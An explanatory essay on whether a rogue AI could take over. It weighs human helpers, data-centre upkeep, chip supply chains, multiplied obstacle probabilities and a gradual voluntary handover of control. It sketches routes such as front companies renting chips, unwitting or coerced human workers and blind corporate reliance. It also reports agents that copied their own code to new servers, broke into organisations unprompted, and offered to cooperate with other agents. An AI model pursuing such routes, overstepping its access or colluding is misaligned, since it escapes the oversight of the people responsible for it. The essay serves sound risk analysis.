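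The more helpers an AI needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each of 3,000 helpers had one chance in 1,000 of going to the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The figure is lower if the helpers don't know what they are serving, because they have less to report. But large projects also attract questions from outsiders such as tax inspectors, neighbours and the bank, and the private arms factory in Lee's example would attract many. Even then, somebody has to take the report seriously, and the first person to say that an AI was behind a construction project might struggle to be believed.

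The need to recruit many people is a weaker obstacle if the AI already works for a large organisation. An agent that schedules a company's repairs gives instructions to hundreds of people, from an address they know, and they have no reason to think of themselves as its helpers. Managers, auditors and customers would still notice if the company's money or machinery were sent somewhere unusual, though perhaps not soon. People might also willingly give such a system more authority, in which case it would not need to deceive anyone.

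Human help has therefore become easier to get in small amounts. AI can pay for it in everyday use, within limits, and can argue for it as well as many people can. There is much less evidence that AI can get help on the scale that a factory or an army would still need. Hiring sites could make even the small jobs safer by checking who the customer is, but at present the checks are mostly on workers. Of the 779 tasks YeckehZaare examined, 241 required workers to prove their identity, while the label that told them whether a person or a bot was hiring was not verified.

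## Keeping power, chips and machines running without people

A rogue AI could lose all its human helpers, either because they discovered what they were working for or because they died. Timothy B. Lee's oldest objection is that its machines would then run out of energy and materials, and nobody would repair them. RAND listed the ability to survive without people among four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction.

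Upkeep without people means an AI keeps its existing power supply, chips, buildings and machines working with no human labour. This is a lower standard than the self-sufficiency Ajeya Cotra discusses in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because the number of AIs would not have to grow.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI.

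### Electricity and cooling

Large AI models run on servers, which typically hold eight specialised chips called GPUs. The servers need constant power, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the building has to remove. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030.

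The biggest sites are growing even faster. Epoch AI measures a site's computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, in Memphis, held the record that September with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The current leader, Colossus 2, has about 11 times as much computing power. A rogue AI that needed a site this large would have few to choose from, all of them conspicuous.

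Some data centres now generate their own electricity. In 2025 the Colossus 1 data centre received a permit for 15 gas turbines totalling 247 megawatts. Such a site depends less on the public grid, but it needs a gas pipeline and mechanics for the turbines. Diesel generators, the usual backup, typically have fuel for a day or two. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel and can run for years with little attention, but a large data centre would need a huge area of panels.

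Cooling is the most automated part of keeping power, chips and machines running. In 2016 Google said that DeepMind's software had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%, by recommending settings to staff. By 2018 Google was letting the software change the settings itself, with operators ready to take over. AI has run cooling equipment in working data centres for years, but it can't mend a leaking pipe or replace a pump. A large data centre typically has between a few dozen and a few hundred permanent staff, and much of their work consists of physical tasks like these.

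### How fast an unattended cluster would decay

Chips and circuit boards also fail. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) covers two years of running Vela, a cluster that IBM uses to train AI models. Hardware faults crashed about 2% of its servers in an average month and as many as 5% in the worst case. The main cause was the board that holds the GPUs. Staff had to take the server out of the cluster, and the supplier usually had to fix or replace it. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve so that a training job can always restart at full size.

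These figures allow a rough estimate of how long such a cluster would last if everybody left. The estimate assumes that:

- every crash puts a server out of use for good;
- the failure rate stays the same as the servers age;
- the electricity, cooling and network keep working;
- the AI can move its work to the remaining servers.

At 2% a month, the share of servers still working after *t* months is 0.98^*t*.

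| Servers lost each month | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Half lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (IBM's average) | 78% | 62% | 48% | 34 months |
| 5% (IBM's worst case) | 54% | 29% | 16% | 14 months |

Keeping a tenth of the servers in reserve would prevent any loss of useful capacity for the first five months at the average failure rate, or for the first two months at the worst rate.

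Data from other clusters give similar results. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware wears out at a rate of 0.3 a year, which would leave 74% of it after one year and 41% after three. The rate is based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average, though replacements fitted in 2017 lasted longer.

Meta's figures are higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. If each hardware failure had permanently disabled a different server, half the servers would have been out of service in about 13 months. That estimate is too pessimistic, because rebooting fixed some faults and the same server could fail repeatedly. For example, seven servers accounted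 for all 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations.

The first assumption is therefore doubtful, but nobody knows how far off it might be. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, both cited in *Leto* (2026). The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. In a cluster of 63 servers described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. An unattended cluster might lose its worst machines early and the rest more slowly, at least until they grew old.

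Failure rates also depend on the people who maintain the hardware. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of several thousand GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by tracking down recurring faults. If each failure had permanently disabled a server, half the cluster would have been lost in about five weeks at the 2% rate and in nearly two years at the 0.1% rate.

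The assumption about electricity, cooling and the network matters most, because a single fault in shared equipment can stop every server at once. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight system-wide outages in 855 days at Delta, an American supercomputer, none of them caused by GPU faults. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. In Meta's job, cooling caused only two of 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining the cooling system throughout. An unattended cluster would probably stop because of a blocked filter or a failed pump long before it ran out of working chips.

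However, engineers can design servers to run without upkeep. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder full of nitrogen and sank it off Orkney. Only six had failed when the company raised it two years later, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land. Modern AI servers produce far more heat, and the cylinder's power came by cable from the shore. Still, 0.7% of the servers failed in two years, a small fraction of what IBM's rate implies, so upkeep might become much easier if companies had a commercial reason to build sealed AI data centres.

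Newer chips may be harder to maintain. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the previous generation, perhaps because they have more memory. But H100s are better at containing errors, so that an error stops a program without disabling the chip.

Software already does much of the work of diagnosing server failures. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test their program, which identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Replacing the server is still mostly manual. Robots have fetched backup tapes in data centres for decades, and the internet exchange company DE-CIX uses robots to plug in fibre-optic cables, but each of these machines does one standard job in a space built for it. No public figures show robots routinely replacing failed AI servers, and the general-purpose robots that might do so still have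 trouble using a dishwasher.

A rogue AI might not need a whole cluster to keep running, because a few servers can run a copy of a leading model, even though training one takes tens of thousands of chips. A handful of copies could in principle outlast the grid by years if they had solar panels, batteries and a robot able to salvage parts, since the world contains millions of AI chips. The robot would have to be much more capable than any on sale, and the copies would eventually need a source of new chips.

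### Chip factories and their suppliers

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could not rule a world without humans unless its infrastructure worked without them. It presents chip factories as the main difficulty, which is probably right because no other part of that infrastructure depends on so few companies.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and it sold 44 in 2024. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can supply. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

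In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines, and people rarely touch the wafers. Lee expects that most routine work is already automated. The remaining staff handle exceptions, such as a machine breaking down.

Lee thinks that if everybody in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know unwritten details such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest from textbooks and experiments. She may be right about the profits, since demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC can make. But relearning would be slow, because an advanced wafer takes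 around three months to go through a factory, and a mistake in an early step may not show until the end.

An AI would not have to copy today's chip industry exactly, because manufacturers chose their methods to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. An AI with no competitors could use simpler machines that draw each pattern with a beam of electrons, a method far too slow for commercial production. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and many other products, and nobody has shown that a small set of machines could make them all.

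### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

China has spent years trying to replace foreign chip suppliers, with far more resources than a rogue AI could expect to start with. One of its largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the computers inside could use, then looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips the buildings probably contained.

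They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion and gives a forecast of 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

China has plenty of electricity, land and engineers, but it is short of good chips above all. American export controls keep Huawei from buying the most advanced ones or the machines to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for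 keeping the export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a site that would use more Huawei chips than Horinger has, and of a newer type. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of the two types at Horinger by March 2026. A country can evidently make a great many AI chips without the best chipmaking machines. But China already had a large electronics industry, could still import many materials, and employs many people in its factories.

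The comparison with Huawei is less relevant to a rogue AI that can use other people's chips. Huawei has to make its own because governments are trying to stop it from buying better ones. An AI with a respectable front company could rent Nvidia's chips like any other customer, and would need to replace the chip industry only if its suppliers discovered what they were dealing with or died.

### Mines and transport

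Chip factories melt their silicon in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz. Mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supply an estimated 70% to 90% or so of the world's total. Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024. Workers restarted production within weeks, and in the meantime manufacturers used their stocks, which would have run out if there had been no workers to reopen the mines.

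Some mines already use self-driving trucks. But Lee points out that if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. Logging and cable repair have the same problem, so he thinks the people an AI needs could not all live in one place.

Materials also have to travel. Ships carry more than 80% of world trade by volume and are crewed by about 1.9 million seafarers. Software does much of the steering on the open sea, but crews maintain the engines and deal with fires and storms. Driverless lorries run commercially on a few American routes, but people still load and inspect them.

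### Robots that build and repair robots

How much repair each robot needs determines whether Lee's regress of robots servicing robots is infinite. If one repair robot can look after ten others, 1,000 robots doing useful work need 100 repairers, which need ten more, which need one, for a total of about 1,111.

More generally, if keeping one robot running takes a fraction *r* of another robot's working time, having 1,000 robots free for other work requires 1,000/(1 − *r*) robots in total. At *r* = 0.9 the total is 10,000, which would be wasteful but possible. If each robot needed another's full-time attention, *r* would be 1, no number would be enough, and Lee would be right. His objection therefore depends on how reliable robots are. In the debate he gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

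Factories have long made the machines that equip other factories, such as lathes that cut parts for new lathes. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. But FANUC buys many of its parts and materials from other companies, and people design the products, install the machines and repair them.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow if robots replaced all its workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with records of each industry's equipment and buildings. An automated economy could reinvest everything it made in more machines, including robots. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand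 together without any running short of supplies. He found that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years when he included construction time.

Binder's calculation is a good answer to the claim that a robot economy could never support itself, because the tables cover every industry that supplies another. But it assumes that AI can do all the work, and Binder says today's systems are not close to that. It also treats each industry as a single entry. Mining is only about 1% of output in his model, so higher mining costs hardly slow growth, but a cheap material can still be essential. For example, chipmakers cannot do without quartz crucibles, even though these make up a tiny part of the price of a chip.

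### Decades or a few years

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does.

Their assumptions about growth differ less than these forecasts do. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. If production doubled every year from the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, it would pass 100 million a year in 2038, and those 13 years are well within Lee's range. If it doubled every two years, it would take until 2051.

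Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether the trend has begun. Cotra thinks it may have, because software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are also far from adequate. He expects companies to keep buying simpler robots that do most of a job and hiring people for the rest, because that is cheaper. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can, with regulation and habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years.

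*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that growth could begin before the robots are ready, with AI first directing human workers. It estimates that workers could become about twice as productive and organisations about three times as effective, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Together these changes could raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the labour, and the amount of labour might eventually double in days. The three multipliers are guesses, as the paper more or less admits, and the tripling from better management seems especially optimistic for industries that already run their factories day and night.

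Even in Binder's model, growth starts slowly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because power stations are expensive and there are already many of them. Robot production would grow on a similar schedule, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he argues that a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. That partly answers Lee's worry about robots' elbows wearing out, since a robot is still worth building if it makes more than one replacement before it breaks.

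Binder also argues that even if robots couldn't do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour, because the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. This depends on people being willing to help. If a rogue AI had lost its human workers, the tasks that robots couldn't do could stop production straight away.

The number of people an AI still needs may therefore matter more than the date when it needs none. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or defectors could be enough. She asked Lee whether a thousand people without special skills, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's directions, might do the remaining work long before robots could. Lee agreed that this could happen a decade or more earlier, but thought it would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would refuse.

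## Whether weaker obstacles add up to a possible takeover

Sceptics need to show only that one obstacle still prevents a takeover, even if the others have weakened since 2016. If a takeover requires access to computers, electricity, weapons, human helpers and a way to keep machines running, an AI that lacks any one of these will fail. Timothy B. Lee's checklist and RAND's four requirements for extinction both assume that an AI must meet every requirement.

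### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an AI has to pass five obstacles, and passing one doesn't change its chance of passing the others. Its chance of passing all five is then the product of the five chances. With invented numbers, a chance of 0.1 at each obstacle gives 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Raising the chance at each to 0.5 gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. A fivefold increase in the chance of passing each obstacle therefore makes passing all five about 3,000 times more likely.

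If an AI has a 50% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles but only a 1% chance of overcoming the fifth, its chance of overcoming all five is 0.5^4 × 0.01, or about 0.06%. Even if the other four obstacles vanished, that chance could not rise above 1%. A sceptic can therefore accept most of the changes since 2016 and remain unworried, as long as one obstacle is still very hard to overcome. The most plausible candidate for that obstacle is upkeep without people.

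Nobody knows the actual probabilities, so the multiplication is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the assumptions than for estimating the risk. Axios collected estimates of the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thought it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10 to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

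For example, it covers only one attempt. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3% chance, would give about a 47% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would strengthen their defences after any failure they noticed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, question whether an AI has to overcome every obstacle. Multiplying the factors together makes the total zero if any one of them is zero, and they think this needs a separate justification for each way things could go wrong. An AI's action can have lasting consequences after the AI stops running, so even the ability to keep running is not always necessary. This point applies better to disasters than to takeover, because an AI that has stopped running cannot govern anyone.

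### Obstacles that weaken together

A single change could weaken several obstacles at once. An AI that became much better at breaking into computers would find it easier to reach grid controls, networked robots and drones. Trust works similarly, since engineers, laboratory staff and soldiers might all follow instructions from a system that had served them well for years.

Suppose the AI is equally likely to be very capable, with a 0.9 chance of passing each of the five obstacles, or much less capable, with a 0.1 chance of passing each. The average chance at each obstacle is still 0.5, but the chance of passing all five is (0.9^5 + 0.1^5)/2, or about 30%, which is nearly ten times what it would be if the obstacles were independent.

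Safeguards can fail together for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information, so their number is a poor measure of how safe a system is. If a power company used one AI model to run its equipment, watch for intruders and advise the engineer on duty, a fault in that model could make all of the company's safeguards fail at once.

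But not every obstacle would weaken in this way. Upkeep depends on motors, mines and chip factories, and skill at hacking does little to improve them. Overcoming one obstacle can also make another harder to overcome. An AI that openly seized weapons would alert the soldiers and engineers whose help it needed, and one that blacked out a grid would cut off electricity to its own computers. In such cases, multiplying the separate chances of overcoming each obstacle overestimates the chance of a takeover.

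### When one thing can replace another

An AI may also have more than one way past an obstacle. If it has two independent ways, each with a 50% chance of working, it fails only when both fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If it had two such ways past each of five obstacles, its chance of passing them all would be about 24%, compared with about 3% if it had only one way past each.

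An AI can hire workers instead of using robots, buy electricity instead of controlling a grid, and rent chips instead of owning a chip factory. But having two alternatives helps less if both can fail for the same reason. For example, robots that need human mechanics are a poor replacement for human workers, because an AI that lost its workers would soon lose the robots too.

A substitute for what the AI lacks matters most when the obstacle is firmest. Suppose an AI has only a 0.01 chance of keeping its machines running without people, but an independent 0.5 chance that people will go on doing the work. The chance that the machines keep running is then about 0.5. If the AI also has a 0.5 chance of overcoming each of four other obstacles, its overall chance is back to about 3%. A firm obstacle therefore prevents a takeover only if the AI has no substitute for what it lacks. Human labour can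 substitute for an AI's inability to maintain its machines for as long as people are willing to work, or do not know what they are working for.

### Whether an AI needs all four of RAND's requirements

RAND's team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American that one is the ability to carry on without people, because the AI would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

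The Existential Risk Observatory suggested in reply that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Such an AI could have people build the robots and factories it lacked. It could depend on people for longer, but it would still need to manage without them before the last of them died. RAND's list of what extinction requires therefore still holds, but RAND's conclusion that the attempt would fail is too strong, because an AI that lacked one requirement might only have to wait.

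The Observatory also objected that RAND examined only three threats and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those. This objection weakens Vermeer's statement that extinction could not happen by accident, which covered only the scenarios his team had studied, but it doesn't show that an accidental route exists.

A takeover needs much less than extinction does. Any goal that conflicted with human control could be enough, and the AI would not need nuclear weapons or a chemical industry if it controlled something else that people could not do without. It could also rely on people for upkeep, but human help would then matter even more than in RAND's scenarios, because the AI would need workers every day for as long as it ruled.

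A takeover of this kind would be easier to begin than extinction, but also easier to undo. If the people who maintained the AI's power supply learned what it was and stopped work together, the AI would lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent disempowerment when people are alive, and perhaps prosperous, but have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. They stress that evidence of serious disruption does not show that the loss would be permanent. Sceptics can fairly ask anyone who predicts a takeover why people could never reverse it.

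### Handing over control

The argument so far assumes that an AI has to take control from people who want to keep it. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from March 2025, argues that people will hand it over "willingly and enthusiastically". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants humanity to stop building more powerful AI before it becomes uncontrollable. The essay gives its author's own views.)

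Businesses connect the best AI they can afford to anything it can improve. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the best available. It would therefore probably be running much of the economy already, with its owners' permission, so most of the obstacles to gaining access to it would be irrelevant.

The essay compares two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One employs a team to understand every trade the AI recommends before making it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. Some organisations may insist on understanding their AI, but competitors who don't will drive them out of business.

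This argument is persuasive about ordinary competition, but it leaves out the cost of mistakes. In August 2012 faulty software lost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor took it over the following year. Other firms learn from losses like that to check their systems. But they would get no such warning about an AI that performed well until it had enough control to do something else.

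MIRI's essay also argues that people would struggle to take control back. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. Switching off AI would be harder, because people would first have to agree that there was a threat. It would also do more harm with each generation of models. If a hospital saved 100 patients a week before it adopted AI and 200 afterwards, returning to its old methods would mean 100 more deaths a week.

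Edison's tribute is weak evidence about what people would do in a real emergency, because turning off the power would not have made anyone safer. In spring 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders at enormous economic cost to slow the spread of Covid-19. But hospitals were already filling up by then, and many people still disputed the danger. The public would see much less evidence of danger from a rogue AI that was still doing its job well.

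A takeover by definition happens against humanity's will, so a handover that people choose is not one. The handover becomes a takeover if people later want control back and cannot get it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that what matters is whether people can reverse the arrangement in practice, since a legal right to switch a system off is little use to an organisation that cannot work without it.

### Evidence of dependence

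The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, describes early evidence. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI to help detect tumours for several months became about 6% worse at detecting them without it. In an experiment, 2,784 people received AI suggestions for labelling data, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

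These effects are modest. The doctors could still find most of the tumours they had found before, and labelling data is a dull task on which people may not have tried hard. But the doctors' skill declined within months, which matters for any plan to go back to manual work in an emergency. The effect could be much larger in people who never learned to work without AI.

Companies are also coming to depend on AI for whole categories of work. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was already writing over 90% of its code in September. Anthropic's engineers could presumably write the code without Claude, but much more slowly, and competitors would overtake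 them. MIRI's essay describes this pressure, and here it applies to a company that would have to act quickly if Claude went rogue.

### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much control to hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to driving, where they say it makes sense for people to drive far less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

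Mills also quoted remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei argued for giving AI the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

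Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes even if it could govern more efficiently. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they were building. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by Mills's report.

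The executives disagree less than the exchange suggests. They all say that people should stay in control, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without people. Amodei's distinction makes sense for a car or a drug but is harder to apply to infrastructure. An AI that balanced an electricity grid from beginning to end would be completing a task, but also deciding whose power to cut in a shortage. If AIs took on enough tasks of that kind, they could end up governing without anybody having voted for it.

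Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect machines to replace people as the driving force in society. In a Harvard lecture he called this a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal's effect will depend largely on where the company sets the limits.

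### Why people might keep control

People sometimes take back control they have given to machines. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after a few bad decisions, and Ukrainian crews ended two blackouts by working the switches by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki say that organisations can make reversal easier by keeping independent backup systems and skilled staff, and by rehearsing the change. They also note that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed institutions to manage their dangers. But those institutions often learned from accidents, and after a takeover that people could not reverse, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

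Waymo was also an easy case, because people could drive instead. An AI that ran a hospital's treatment or a country's payments would be much harder to remove. MIRI's essay is right that reversal becomes harder as dependence grows, but it goes too far in treating this as inevitable. A hospital can pay for staff to practise without AI, just as it pays for a backup generator.

Defenders can also use the same tools as a rogue AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort in the autumn of 2026, which some people called "Black October", to disclose critical flaws that advanced AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. But defenders might not keep up even with the same tools, and they may not have them. Castro notes that staff at Anthropic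 and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies can safely release some of their strongest models. If one of those models went rogue, outside defenders might have nothing as good.

Another reason to doubt that an AI could take over is that AI systems have many owners. An AI that gained control of one company's machines would still face rival companies that have their own AI systems and would want to stop it. In its statement, OpenAI says that competition helps prevent concentration of power. In its essay, MIRI concedes that organisations currently use a patchwork of models and that this might continue forever. But it points out that every major developer is trying to build one system that does everything best, and that AI makes it cheaper for customers to switch to whichever model is ahead.

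Rivalry is a safeguard, but it also gives companies a reason to skip the checks that would catch a rogue AI, as in the example of the two investment firms. Systems with different owners may still make the same mistakes if they are built on the same model or trained on similar data, and one agent in AISI's July exercise offered to cooperate with others. A hundred companies would offer much less protection if they all used one developer's model than if each had its own.

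### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They were considering cases so severe that people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. For that to happen, an AI would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its owners allow it to do.

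Bengio and colleagues based their judgement largely on the fact that an AI would have to use several abilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The agents they reviewed lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model had copied what it took to be its own code to new servers, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. They had seen only simple forms of the worrying behaviours, mostly in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

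That judgement predates Claude Mythos Preview, the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI's exercise in July. Agents have since broken into real organisations without being instructed to, and some victims did not notice. The finding that such behaviour appears mainly in laboratories and usually fails is therefore out of date. The point about combination has held up better, because each incident involved a short series of actions for an assigned task, and none required an agent to keep control against determined opposition.

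The incidents also depended heavily on the setting, in which the agents had internet access and usually lacked some of their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards similar choices in ordinary use, since limiting what an AI may access or do takes time and money.
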